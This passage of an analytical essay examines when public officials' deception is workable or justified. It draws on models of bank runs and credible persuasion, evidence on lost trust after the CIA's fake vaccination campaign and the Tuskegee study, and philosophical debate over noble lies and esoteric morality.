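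They also apply the idea to many depositors who each have slightly inaccurate private information about the bank. The bank's strength is the share of its depositors that it can afford to lose. With the payoffs used above, except that withdrawing after the bank has failed pays nothing, their formulas give these results:

| Chance that the shock arrives before the alert | Banks that panic destroys |
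|---|---|
| No alert | those that could lose up to 50% of depositors |
| 50% | those that could lose up to 33% |
| 10% | those that could lose up to 9% |
| 1% | those that could lose up to 1% |

In the basic model, the alert prevents panic only if people are also unsure whether the bank is sound, fragile or doomed. If both depositors know it is fragile, each may run for fear that the other will. Even an early announcement that the bank is not doomed can revive the panic, because it removes some of the doubt that gives depositors a reason to wait for the alert. People must also be free to choose when to act, and the action the authority wants to prevent must be irreversible.

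The authority has to observe withdrawals and judge the bank's condition well. Basak and Zhou find that the policy can still work if the authority occasionally fails to issue an alert. A mistaken alert is more dangerous, because everyone would withdraw and a healthy bank might fail.

Their model assumes the authority can commit to the alert in advance. They point out that an authority that cares only about preventing disaster does not need this power, because it sounds the alert only when disaster is inevitable and staying silent would not prevent it. An authority that also wants to slow withdrawals from a doomed bank would be tempted to break its promise. In the two-depositor example, the alert would reliably prevent panic only if the regulator sounded it in more than five-sixths of the cases where failure had become inevitable.

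Bank stress tests, which estimate whether banks could withstand a future shock, are the closest real-world equivalent. US regulators announced the procedures for their first large test in February 2009 and published the results in May. Basak and Zhou cite several studies that found it effective, and an argument that European tests worked less well because they came too late. But the US and European tests also differed in other ways, and a depositor who fears a run might not wait three months for results.

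### Swapping the results

Investors can see how many banks pass a stress test more easily than they can see how the regulator decided. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2021) therefore treat a reporting policy as credible only if the sender, such as a regulator, could not gain by changing which cases get which message while sending each message as often as before.

One example is a used-car dealer with 30 good cars in every hundred. The dealer earns 2 from selling any car, but keeping a good one is worth 1 and keeping a bad one is worth nothing. Buyers want a car only if the chance that it is good is at least one half. A dealer who could commit to a rule for passing cars would pass all the good ones and three in seven of the bad ones, and buyers would buy the 60 per cent that passed. But the dealer could secretly fail all the good cars and pass the same number of additional bad ones,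 leaving the totals unchanged. The dealer would then sell as many cars while keeping the good ones, so buyers who expect this buy nothing. A school that grades its students by the same rule would lose by swapping grades if it gains more from placing able students than weak ones.

The official in the running example also passes, because swapping warnings would gain the official nothing. The revised version, *Credible Persuasion* (2022), shows that the results also hold approximately when the number of cases is large but finite. They therefore apply better to car dealers, who sell many cars, than to pandemic agencies, which face few pandemics.

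Lin and Liu then consider a regulator who wants what is best for society and has to persuade two large investors to keep their money in a bank. If both stay, the bank is safe. If either leaves, it may default. The regulator assumes that investors will stay only if staying would pay even if the other left. Compared with both leaving, the regulator's gain from keeping both is

2 × return on each investor's money + chance of default × L

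where L is the cost of a crisis to society. Healthier banks earn higher returns and are less likely to default. Some made-up figures show why the size of L matters:

| | Healthy bank | Weak bank |
|---|---|---|
| Return on each investor's money | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of default if investors leave | 10% | 50% |
| Regulator's gain from keeping them, L = 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Regulator's gain from keeping them, L = 50 | 15 | 27 |

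The regulator would rather pass the healthy bank than the weak one when L is 10, but when L is 50 it would rather fail the healthy bank and pass the weak one in its place. Investors who see only the number of passes will expect this swap and learn nothing from the results. Lin and Liu prove that the regulator can use the best stress test if L is low enough, but can convey no information if L is high enough. The high cost of a crisis may therefore be the reason investors can't believe the regulator.

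Basak and Zhou's alert would probably pass this test if the authority cared only about preventing disasters, because withholding the alert would not save a doomed bank and a false alert could destroy a healthy one. In Lin and Liu's model, reassurance can save even the weakest bank, so the authority would be tempted to give it falsely.

### When there is not enough to go round

Some panic buying works like a bank run. A shop might have 100 packs of a product and serve 100 households that each need one. If households expect calm, each buys one pack. If they expect others to take three, they rush to take three too, and the first 33 households take 99 of the packs. A limit of one pack per household prevents the second outcome, whatever people believe.

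Hospitals face a different problem, because they may have more patients than beds even if nobody panics. A longer queue also discourages other people from joining, so Hu and Zhou's model of crowded hospitals has only one equilibrium for any given belief about the disease. Each person who visits a crowded hospital still lowers everyone else's chance of admission, without taking this into account.

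In this example, whose numbers are not from the paper, a hospital has 50 beds for 100 people, whose chances of needing care are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each person knows their own chance. A visit reduces a person's payoff by 1, and needing care but not getting it reduces it by the severity of the disease. The hospital cannot yet tell who needs care, so it admits people at random if more than 50 come.

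If people think the severity is 2, the 50 people whose chance of needing care is at least one half come, and the hospital is exactly full. If they know it is 3, 60 people come and the hospital admits 50, of whom 35 need care. Had they thought it was 2, only 50 would have come, and on average 37.5 of them would have needed care.

Now suppose the severity is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and the authority commits to saying the same thing in both cases, so people expect 2. The table shows the total benefit of hospital care minus the cost of visits.

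| Policy | Severity 1 | Severity 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, random admission | 0 | 45 | 22.5 |
| Same message in both cases, random admission | −12.5 | 62.5 | 25 |
| Truth, admission by need | 0 | 62.5 | 31.25 |

Hiding the severity helps slightly on average, though it causes 50 wasteful visits when the disease is mild. If the hospital could instead admit the people most likely to need care, and the others knew this and stayed at home, telling the truth would be better still, and there would be no reason to deceive. Such perfect rationing is unlikely early in an epidemic, however, and the published version of Hu and Zhou's paper finds that withholding information can still help when hospitals can screen patients only partly.

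In the model, a small increase in hospital beds may lead the authority to hide some higher severities that it would previously have disclosed, while disclosing more of the lower ones. Further increases lead to more disclosure, without also hiding more, only once the policy already prevents all crowding. The authority may also disclose the worst severities, because hiding them would require it to exaggerate too many mild ones. It may hide a wider range of severities when the disease is more infectious.

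Purchase limits on masks in 2020 could have reduced hoarding, but hospitals might still have run short if millions of people had each bought a few. Reserving stocks for hospitals would have addressed that shortage directly and left officials free to describe the evidence accurately. Both measures take time to organise, so officials have the strongest motive to mislead in the first days of a shortage.

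Oyarzun, Hedlund and Hernandez-Chanto study precautions against infection. They find that when one person's efforts encourage another's, it is best to hide middling infection rates if people would otherwise jump from doing nothing to doing everything they can, which the paper calls "frenzy". They also identify conditions under which full disclosure is best when one person's efforts replace another's.

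### Governments that are too optimistic

False good news can also encourage useful activity. In *Optimism, Complementarity and Welfare* (Galvão, 2025), entrepreneurs decide whether to start businesses, which earn more if enough others start one too. The government knows whether times are good and wants to appear competent. Efficient governments produce good times more often than inefficient ones. In the equilibrium Galvão studies, efficient governments always tell the truth, while inefficient ones sometimes claim that times are good when they are bad.

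False official claims that economic conditions are good can help people in bad times if trust in the claims is low. The slight increase in optimism leads businesses to invest more, and each benefits from the others' investment. If trust is too high, people invest even when their businesses are likely to fail, and the boom may turn into a crisis. In good times, lying does only harm, because it makes people doubt true reports and invest too little.

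Galvão works out the effects separately for good and bad times. A simpler example shows why citizens may lose overall. Suppose a person who invests x receives

(productivity + average investment/4) × x − x²/2

and productivity is 1 in a bad year and 3 in a good one. With one good year in every four, a government that always claims times are good leaves people expecting an average productivity of 1.5.

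| | Payoff in a bad year | Payoff in a good year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know the truth | 0.89 | 8 | 2.67 |
| People expect 1.5 every year | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The false reports raise the payoff slightly in bad years but lower it much more in good ones. If people fully believed a false report in a bad year, they would invest so much that the payoff would fall to 0. Galvão also cites Herrera, Ordoñez and Trebesch, who found that rising government popularity predicts financial crises in emerging economies better than a credit boom does. This finding fits the idea that governments put popularity first, but it does not show that false reports cause the crises.

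### How often do people panic?

In 2020, President Trump said he had played down the coronavirus to avoid creating panic. Several researchers interviewed for Global Health NOW's *Do Societies Panic?* thought the premise that the public would panic was wrong. Monica Schoch-Spana, a medical anthropologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was an "incredibly rare social phenomenon" for people to be overcome by emotion and put themselves above others. The epidemiologist Anthony Mawson said that even a scramble to escape a burning building is usually rational, and that people run towards those they love as well as away from danger.

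Schoch-Spana added that people tend to underestimate danger even when experts warn them. If so, an official who plays down a threat to prevent flight is probably worsening this underestimation, which is a bigger problem than flight. Lawrence Gostin, a specialist in health law, went further, saying that hiding the truth is the surest way to create fear and panic. The article gives his claim less support, since it reports that people who received mixed messages became confused and distrusted medical experts but did not panic. These are expert opinions rather than measurements, though the experts agree that mass panic is rare.

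Research on how crowds behave in fires provides little evidence about hoarding. A household may calmly buy extra food because it expects empty shelves, and still leave its neighbours without any. An official who fears shortages therefore needs evidence about stocks and purchases.

Financial runs can happen with even less emotion. The depositors in Basak and Zhou's game are fully rational, and each runs only because the other might, so the rarity of mass panic is no reason to dismiss a regulator's fear of a bank run. But the risk of bank runs does not justify a health minister's fear that news of a dangerous virus will cause a stampede, because people do not usually gain by fleeing before their neighbours.

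## What exposed deception does to trust and behaviour

The repeated-game models assume a penalty for an exposed lie but do not measure one. In the honesty condition, a single exposed false warning makes people ignore the official permanently. Real penalties could be smaller or shorter, or could fall on people who told no lie. The best measurements come from medicine, where researchers can count vaccinations and visits to doctors and also ask people whom they trust.

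### A fake vaccination campaign

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city as cover for collecting DNA from children in the compound. The health workers Afridi hired did not know the purpose, and the Pakistani health authorities did not know about the campaign at all. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July. Islamist groups had long claimed that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and the Pakistani Taliban now added that vaccinators might be spies.

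Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, measured how vaccination changed after the revelation, using household survey records for 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the dose recorded on a vaccination card. They compared children born after the revelation with children whose parents had probably already decided about vaccination when it came out, and tested whether the change was larger in districts that had voted more heavily for Islamist parties in 2008.

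| First dose of vaccine | Average share of children vaccinated | Fall for each standard deviation of Islamist support |
|---|---|---|
| Polio | 42% | 5.8 percentage points |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus | 45% | 5.4 percentage points |
| Measles | 28% | 5.4 percentage points |

These are falls of 12 to 20 per cent. The difference between districts at the 90th and 10th percentiles of Islamist support was 23 to 39 per cent. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, which nearly doubled the average.

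Distrust spread beyond vaccines. In the more Islamist districts, parents of sick children became less likely to consult formal doctors, and the share of mothers who gave birth with a traditional attendant rose by 3.8 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no evidence in official records that vaccinators had stopped visiting these districts more than others, and their sample ends before the Taliban began killing health workers in July 2012.

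It is harder to say how much of the damage came from the lie itself. In the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age looked much the same before and after the revelation, even though the mainstream media had covered the ruse well. Rates fell more where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives or traditional gatherings. For polio, the fall was also about 3 points larger for girls than for boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour. The survey of news habits dates from 2013, so the ruse may have changed those habits too. Still, the exposed lie most likely did its harm mainly by making an existing hostile story easier to believe. The models of reputation don't include a third party that competes to tell people what an exposed lie meant.

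The models also assume that the harm from an exposed deception falls on the deceiver. The CIA had no credibility with Pakistani parents to lose, so the harm fell instead on the country's health services and on children who missed their vaccines. After the deans of twelve American public health schools protested, the White House announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

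These figures allow a rough check on the honesty condition. If the discount factor is 0.95 and exposure is certain, the threat of total and permanent disbelief deters an official from lying when the stakes are up to 6.3 times those of an ordinary emergency. If an exposed lie instead permanently reduced the public's response by 14 per cent, as the polio figure would suggest, the limit would be about 0.9, and the official would lie even in an ordinary emergency. A 39 per cent reduction would put the limit at about 2.5. However, the comparison between districts misses any fall that was the same everywhere, and people might punish their health ministry more severely for its own lie than for somebody else's.

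### The Tuskegee study

From 1932 to 1972, researchers in the United States followed 399 Black men with syphilis to observe the untreated disease, even though an effective treatment was available for much of that time. Claudio (2007), in *Environmental Justice*, notes that people often cite the study to explain why Black Americans might distrust medical research. Alsan and Wanamaker (2018), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure how the study's disclosure in 1972 affected people who had not taken part.

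Alsan and Wanamaker compared older Black men with other groups, before and after the Tuskegee syphilis study was disclosed in 1972, at different distances from its victims. General changes in American medicine should have affected all the groups, and long-standing local problems should have shown up before 1972, so a change only among older Black men, only after the disclosure and mostly near the victims, is more likely to have come from the disclosure. They found that these men came to distrust medicine more, saw doctors less often both in and out of hospital, and died at higher rates. Their estimates imply that life expectancy at age 45 fell by up to 1.5 years for Black men, about 35 per cent of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

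*The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, a reassessment in Econ Journal Watch, disputes this. It accepts that the Tuskegee study could plausibly have made Black Americans distrust doctors, but argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty methods, and concludes that there is no credible evidence that the study raised mortality among Black men. An effect of 1.5 years is very large for news about an experiment on a few hundred people, and needs stronger support than one disputed analysis. The finding that distrust rose is easier to believe than the estimated effect on mortality.

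In a model that accompanies the study, Alsan and Wanamaker let beliefs about doctors depend on prior beliefs, people's own experience of medicine and how close they are to the victims, whereas in the standard reputation model everybody sees the same record and draws the same conclusion. If Alsan and Wanamaker are right, one exposed deception can badly damage an agency's standing with one group and barely affect it with another, as happened in Pakistan.

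Tuskegee is also a poor guide to the damage an exaggerated warning would do, because the researchers not only lied to the men but also let them go without treatment. People who avoided doctors after 1972 may have feared being harmed more than being misled, and a lie alone would create less of that fear.

### Open, vague and reassuring messages

Experiments can isolate the effect of a message by randomly assigning people to read different versions. Petersen, Bor and colleagues did this in 2021 with more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. Some messages openly described a vaccine's features, whether good, neutral or bad, while others were vague and reassuring.

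Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to take it, but raised trust in the health authorities and limited belief in conspiracy theories. Openness about neutral or good features increased support. Vague reassurance lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy beliefs, without making people more willing to take the vaccine. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen describes the dilemma for politicians, who want as many vaccinations as possible now but will need people to believe them when another dose is due or the next crisis comes.

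There is therefore a trade-off between acceptance now and trust later, but being vague is a bad way to make it. Readers seem to have noticed that something was missing and assumed the worst, much as the sceptics in Kartik's model treat a range as a claim of its least impressive value. Authorities might be more tempted to describe a bad vaccine as a good one in precise, confident language. Judging by the responses to openly good news, that would probably raise acceptance until somebody found out. The experiment did not test what happens after a lie is exposed.

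Persuasion may also be less necessary than officials think. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* describes two British experiments that compared persuasive messages with messages that set out risks, benefits and uncertainties. According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, readers overall found the balanced version of a message about COVID vaccines no less trustworthy. Readers who were neutral or negative about the vaccine, the group officials most need to reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

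Talking about uncertainty doesn't always help. In 2025 the CDC changed its message about vaccines to one that stressed uncertainty and departed from the scientific consensus. *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a study in Science led by Robert Böhm of the University of Vienna, tested the new message on 2,989 American adults. LISAvienna reports that people who read it thought side effects more likely, were less sure that vaccines were safe and were less inclined to get vaccinated. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), even subtle changes of wording can have similar effects.

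Petersen's open messages and the CDC's new one both gave people reasons for doubt, but only Petersen's raised trust in the authorities. This may be because Petersen's messages described specific drawbacks, whereas the CDC's expressed more doubt than the evidence supported. Overstating uncertainty can be deceptive by Sobel's definition. Böhm recommends that agencies explain how any uncertainty fits into the overall research and say clearly what people should do.

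### Falling trust has other causes

The CDC experiment also shows that trust can fall without anybody exposing a lie. This makes it difficult to say how much the mask advice or the herd-immunity figures reduced trust in American health agencies. People who learned that Fauci had shaded his estimates had also lived through lockdowns and many deaths, and many had heard politicians they supported attack him. A drop in trust between 2019 and 2022 would combine the effects of all of these. Comparing Republicans with Democrats does not isolate the effect of Fauci's admission, because the two groups heard different accounts of it.

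In a cleaner test, researchers would tell a random half of a sample about an official's admission, then ask everyone how they would respond to a warning about something else, such as contaminated water. Random assignment would make the two halves similar in party and in their experience of the pandemic. If the half who heard about the admission were less willing to boil their water, the gap would measure the penalty, including its spread to another subject. Asking again six months later would show how long it lasted. This design would probably still understate the effect on people who had already heard about the admission.

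Asking people directly gives weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID vaccines. Almost 35 per cent said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91 per cent blamed communication they could not understand, more than the roughly 61 per cent who felt that important information was missing. People who dislike a vaccine may look for respectable reasons afterwards, and the survey did not include people who were never hesitant. But the answers fit the Pakistani evidence that doubts about one vaccine can spread to others.

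### When people approve of the lie

Some lies make people trust the liar more. In *Prosocial Lies*, Levine and Schweitzer (2015) had volunteers meet or watch somebody who either told the truth or told a lie that benefited another person. The volunteers then played a trust game, in which a player can pass money to a partner in the hope of getting some back. They passed more money to people who had lied to help somebody than to people whose honesty had left that person worse off. Intentions affected trust far more than whether the statement was true.

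In the last of these experiments, however, well-meant lies reduced trust, so the earlier results are weaker support for officials who lie in the public interest than they seem. This experiment used a different game, in which players had to decide whether to rely on what a partner told them or check it. People can believe that somebody means well and still want to verify what they say.

An emergency is much closer to the second game, except that the public usually cannot check what officials say. Residents deciding whether to evacuate need to know whether the flood is coming, and an official's kindness does not help them judge that. The models combine kindness and truthfulness into a single reputation for honesty. Levine and Schweitzer's results suggest treating them separately, since the same lie can make an official seem kinder but less truthful.

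The experiments also resemble a doctor comforting one patient more than a Surgeon General addressing a country. The lies in them had a clear beneficiary and an obvious motive, which is rarely true when an official speaks to millions. The advice against masks may have protected health workers, but a shop assistant who followed it gained little and may have gone without protection. People would also have to work out for themselves that the official meant well, and those who already disliked the government would be unlikely to assume so.

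### Why distrust might never end

*Persuasion in the Long Run* (Ko, 2025) offers one explanation for why some distrust lasts. In its model, the sender publishes a reporting rule and always follows it. Listeners accept the rule at first but suspect that the messages may be noise, sent just as often but unrelated to the facts. They keep checking both theories against the record, and stop responding to the messages once the record is more than α times as likely under the noise theory as under the published rule, even though their suspicion is wrong.

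Suppose the official in the running example warns in every severe emergency and half of the mild ones, and that people who carry on as usual never find out how bad the threat was. A warning followed by a severe threat has probability 1/3 under the official's rule and 2/9 under the noise theory, so it multiplies the noise theory's likelihood relative to the rule by 2/3. A false alarm has probabilities 1/3 and 4/9, so it multiplies that relative likelihood by 4/3. If α is below 4/3, people give up immediately if the first warning turns out to be false, which happens half the time.

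After that, the official cannot regain their attention, because they carry on as usual in every emergency and so learn nothing about the threats. They see only how often the official gives warnings, and both theories predict the same frequency. The official keeps their attention less than half the time and so averages less than 1/3 in the long run. An honest official would average 1/3, because an honest record never makes the noise theory seem more likely. Ko proves a similar result for a seller whose goods are usually poor.

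If listeners are more tolerant and give up only when the record is more than twice as likely under the noise theory, the chance that they ever give up is at most one half. A patient official then does at least as well by exaggerating as by being honest.

What people can see after they stop listening to warnings matters even more. Someone who ignores a flood warning will still notice the flood. Ko shows that if people learn the truth whether they take precautions or carry on as normal, mistaken distrust eventually disappears, because they keep seeing that severe threats come with warnings. A patient authority can then safely use the warning rule that would be best in a single emergency.

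Deception is safest when people who respond as the sender wants cannot find out the truth. In Ko's example, a traffic authority puts up a warning sign whenever police are checking speeds and on three in seven occasions when they are not. Drivers who slow down never learn whether the police were there. Those who see no sign can speed without getting caught, which confirms that the signs are informative. So no driver has a reason to become suspicious. An evacuation order may work the same way if the attack never comes and people cannot tell whether the police prevented it.

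Vaccines are closer to the first case, in which distrust reinforces itself. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann point out that people can learn little about a vaccine's effectiveness from their own experience. Most unvaccinated children never catch polio, so a parent who refuses the vaccine because of a rumour will probably see nothing to contradict it. Ko's model therefore predicts that distrust will last longer after an exposed lie about vaccines than after one about the weather forecast.

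### Getting trust back

Parents in Pakistan did begin to return to vaccination. Children born around the time of the revelation remained less likely to be vaccinated, but the effect was weaker among those born after mid-2012. Around then, vaccinators began bringing in religious leaders who supported vaccination, carrying books of religious rulings, and showing parents phone videos explaining that vaccines were safe and acceptable in Islam. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann suggest that this helped, though they did not test it separately. Some opposition remains. *Engage less, provide more* (2025) examines community health workers' views on how to overcome resistance to polio vaccination in the country.

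Governments can also face distrust that no single lie caused. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014 and 2015, the Liberian government sent people door to door to persuade residents to follow its containment rules. Tsai, Morse and Blair (2020), in *Building Credibility and Cooperation in Low-Trust Settings*, combined a representative survey of Monrovia, the capital, with data on where the campaign had reached. They found that the campaign made people more likely to take precautions, support unpopular control measures and trust the government in general. The government did not choose the areas at random, so those it reached may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the results held under several methods of comparison.

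More than 80 interviews in 40 communities suggested that the campaign worked because the people knocking on doors lived in the neighbourhoods they visited, where residents could watch what they did and hold them to account. In the repeated game, a neighbour who lies faces a high chance of exposure and a penalty that a distant minister would escape. The campaign probably succeeded because it used speakers who had more reason to tell the truth.

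None of this evidence supports the permanent and total disbelief that the simplest honesty condition assumes. The Pakistani penalty was partial, fell mostly on districts already open to the Taliban's message and began to fade within about a year. This is closer to the temporary punishments in Kivinen and Kuzmics' model, except that officials had to work to end the penalty. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite studies of medical abuse, including Tuskegee and French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa, as evidence that distrust can last for generations. But those cases involved serious mistreatment as well as deception, and the Tuskegee estimates are still disputed.

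The assumption that people treat official bodies as one speaker has better support, at least within medicine. Vaccinators and doctors in Pakistan lost some of their patients because of a spy agency's deception. This spillover gives honest agencies a reason to police the others, as the twelve deans tried to do. It can also weaken their own reason to be honest, because an agency that people already distrust because of another's lie has less credibility to lose by lying.

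## When a workable deception would also be justified

If exposed lies usually reduce trust less than the simplest models assume, officials may often benefit from deceiving people. Whether the public also benefits is a separate question, and a deception that benefits the public may still be wrong. The running example shows how the answers can differ.

| Policy | Official's average payoff | Public's, if precautions protect only those who take them | Public's, if each precaution against a mild threat also spares others harm worth 2 |
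|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warnings | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| False alarms in half of mild emergencies | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Honest warnings, plus an order to take precautions every time | 1 | 1/3 | 5/3 |

The false alarms always benefit the official, but they benefit the public only if precautions protect other people. Even then, an official who could openly order precautions would struggle to defend the false alarms, because an order would do more good and mislead nobody. False alarms would serve the public better than an order only if enforcing the order cost more than 1/3 per person in the average emergency.

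### An argument for deceiving, in five premises

An official who wants to justify a deception by its results needs five things to be true:

1. People would act worse if they knew the truth.
2. The official can foresee this.
3. No honest measure would do as well.
4. The gain outweighs the lost credibility.
5. The gain goes to the public.

The truth is most likely to do harm when it gives people a good reason to leave a burden to others. Sandman's example is measles vaccination. From 2010 to 2020 the United States had fewer than 300 measles cases a year. About one child in 20 with measles gets pneumonia, so 300 cases would lead to about 15 cases of pneumonia. American children also received nearly ten million doses of the vaccine a year. About one dose in 200,000 causes anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, so those doses would lead to about 50 cases. Sandman concludes that the vaccine is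 a greater risk to any one child than measles is, as long as nearly all other children are vaccinated. But if many parents refused the vaccine for this reason, measles would return, and it killed 400 to 500 Americans a year before there was a vaccine. He says almost nobody in medicine would explain this comparison to a hesitant parent.

Sandman's comparison is misleading, however, because measles mostly infects the small minority of children who are unvaccinated. If one child in 20 is unvaccinated and all the cases are among these children, an unvaccinated child's risk of pneumonia is nearly six times a vaccinated child's risk of anaphylaxis. The supposedly dangerous truth, that a child is safer unvaccinated, may therefore be false. Private and public interests sometimes conflict, as when people decide how much to go out during an epidemic, but officials can be wrong about whether they face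 such a conflict.

Sandman (2021), in *Public Health Messaging that Aims to Persuade the Audience*, argues that officials are untrustworthy mainly because they don't trust the public to bear the truth. They mislead with literally true statements if they can and lie if they feel they must. Because they are leading people towards healthy choices, they do not feel dishonest. Local health officers and journalists then restate the false impression in their own words and unknowingly say something plainly false. This is a good objection to deception by officials who expect people to overreact, especially since mass panic is rare. It does not address free-riding, because calm and well-informed people may still leave burdens to others.

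Officials are better at judging threats than at predicting how people will respond to them. Director, in *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, accepts that they can usually tell how dangerous a disease is. But to justify lying about masks, they would have needed good reason to believe that the truth would make shops sell out of them, that hospitals would then run short, and that the lie would do less harm in the long run. Noah Smith similarly writes on Noahpinion that experts "aren't experts on the topic of when to lie". He gives the example of his fellow economists, who left the losers from free trade out of their public case for it because they feared that people were already biased against foreigners and markets. Smith thinks more candour might have helped governments prepare for the harm.

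Director adds that officials have often feared safety measures would make people careless. The World Health Organization cited this fear as a reason for caution about masks. Reviews of research on helmets, HPV vaccination and two ways of preventing HIV found no evidence of this effect.

Honest announcements also rest on forecasts, but an official whose honest announcement turns out badly can change the policy without having to admit to misleading anyone. Director accepts that an official needs less confidence when the stakes are catastrophic. A lie with a 10 per cent chance of preventing human extinction may be permissible even if one with the same chance of preventing a mild harm is not. By the same reasoning, any chance that the lie will make the catastrophe worse also counts for more.

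Director suggests that the government could have avoided lying by letting only medical workers buy masks, ordering manufacturers to make more, and telling everyone else to make their own from cloth. Director argues that short, limited coercion does less lasting harm than a lie. People can also see an order and challenge it. The time needed to organise rationing would justify, at most, a lie that lasted until rationing began. During that time, officials could also ask people to leave the masks for nurses without claiming that masks don't work.

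The fourth premise has some support. Sandman reports that polio campaigners in developing countries spent decades denying that the oral vaccine could cause polio, although they knew that it occasionally did and were tracking the cases. He urged them to tell the truth, and they refused. He now concedes that the lie seems to have done more good than harm. He writes that his belief that dishonesty eventually backfires is arguably "grounded more in ideology than in evidence".

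In contrast, he also describes the Philippine campaign for Dengvaxia, a vaccine against the tropical disease dengue. Second dengue infections are often severe, and experts suspected that the vaccine acted like a first infection in children who had never had the disease. Officials did not tell parents. When the truth came out a few months later, the campaign collapsed and vaccination against other diseases declined too.

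Suppose a lie would save 100 lives, but its exposure would cause 1,000 deaths. The lie saves lives on average only if the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent. An official who puts the chance at 5 per cent expects a net saving of 50 lives, but if it is really 20 per cent, the lie causes a net loss of 100 lives on average. The philosopher Sissela Bok (2006), in *The Burden of Deceit in Public Life*, argues that liars tend to make this kind of mistake, overrating both their good will and their chances of escaping detection. They also overlook the harm to their judgement, to their profession and to trust in general. In 1960 President Eisenhower authorised a false story that an American spy plane shot down over the Soviet Union had been on a weather mission. The Soviet leader then revealed the captured pilot's identity. Eisenhower later said he had "not realized how high a price we would pay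 for that lie".

Finally, officials can confuse the public's interest with some other goal. Director describes how Philadelphia's head of public health, Wilmer Krusen, let a parade of hundreds of thousands of people go ahead during the 1918 influenza pandemic. The parade was meant to raise money for the war, and Krusen feared that restrictions would cause panic and hurt the war effort. Many people died as a result. Even if winning the war was also in the public interest, the people at the parade had no chance to weigh that goal against the risk to their lives.

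A deception that benefits the public may still harm the people deceived. In 1981 Sandman was helping an American Cancer Society chapter sell courses on giving up smoking to employers. The chapter commissioned a study to show how much smokers cost their companies, but it found that smokers saved them money by dying sooner after retirement. The chapter suppressed the result and kept claiming that smokers cost companies money. Employees who gave up smoking gained, while companies paid for a saving that did not exist. The averages in the table can also hide people who are made worse off. Someone whom other people's precautions cannot protect gets 2/3 under the false alarms instead of 1.

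### Judging a policy instead of a single lie

Even if all five premises hold in an emergency, an official may still have reason not to lie. Bok thinks the most serious mistake is to weigh a lie's harms and benefits in isolation. Other officials can use the same justification, and some will use it badly. Suppose a well-judged lie saves 100 lives, a badly judged one causes 50 deaths, and every lie causes another 30 deaths through lost trust. Letting officials lie whenever they feel sure then saves lives on balance only if they are right more than about 53 per cent of the time.

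A Cato Institute commentary argues that one noble lie sets a precedent for less noble ones, with no natural stopping point. Director would accept only a principle that people would be comfortable seeing their ideological enemies use. In the models, too, people respond to what they believe an official generally does.

This reasoning seems to depend on somebody discovering the lie, because an undiscovered lie sets no precedent and doesn't reduce trust. If the stakes are hidden, people may be unable to tell when officials are lying, even if they know that officials sometimes do.

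### The defence of secret exceptions

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this consequence of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In a passage reproduced in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he wrote that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and that people who hold this opinion should keep it fairly secret.

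The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains why Sidgwick thought lying needed such secrecy. He compared lying with celibacy, since either would be disastrous if everyone practised it. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people will still want to marry, but people's reluctance to lie would fade if they all thought lying was acceptable.

*Secrecy in consequentialism*, by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends Sidgwick. Their hardest example, which the blog Bet On It quotes in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, is a surgeon who could kill a patient during a delicate operation without anyone suspecting, and use the organs to save four others. They say that killing the patient would be right, but only in the rare case where the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend it to others.

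The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In Walker's interview *Peter Singer — Moral Truths and Moral Secrets*, Singer describes the criticism as an objection to an elite that teaches everyone else simple rules and breaks them itself. Singer agrees that the colonisers' belief in their own superiority was objectionable, but denies that secret exceptions require such a belief. This is a fair reply to the charge of colonialism, but secret exceptions still divide the people who know the real policy from the people who live under it, and an official who lies to the public depends on that division.

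Williams also objected, in *The point of view of the universe*, an essay on Sidgwick, that the theory separates the justification of people's moral dispositions from the dispositions themselves. An official would have to be sincerely committed to honesty and also see that commitment as a tool to put aside when it stopped being useful.

Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, thinks defenders of secrecy can answer many of the usual objections, for example by saying that deception is usually but not always wrong. Cholbi's own objection concerns a policy's benefits and burdens. People have special knowledge of what a burden means to them, so nobody can properly justify imposing it on them in secret. An official who talks people out of wearing masks, for instance, cannot find out which of them are caring for a sick parent at home.

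Philosophers disagree about whether moral principles must be fit to be publicly known. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that this requirement assumes, rather than shows, that utilitarianism is wrong, and that it demands too much. Hooker (2010), in *Publicity in morality*, replies to de Lazari-Radek and Singer that people must be able to teach moral rules openly and use them to justify their conduct to others.

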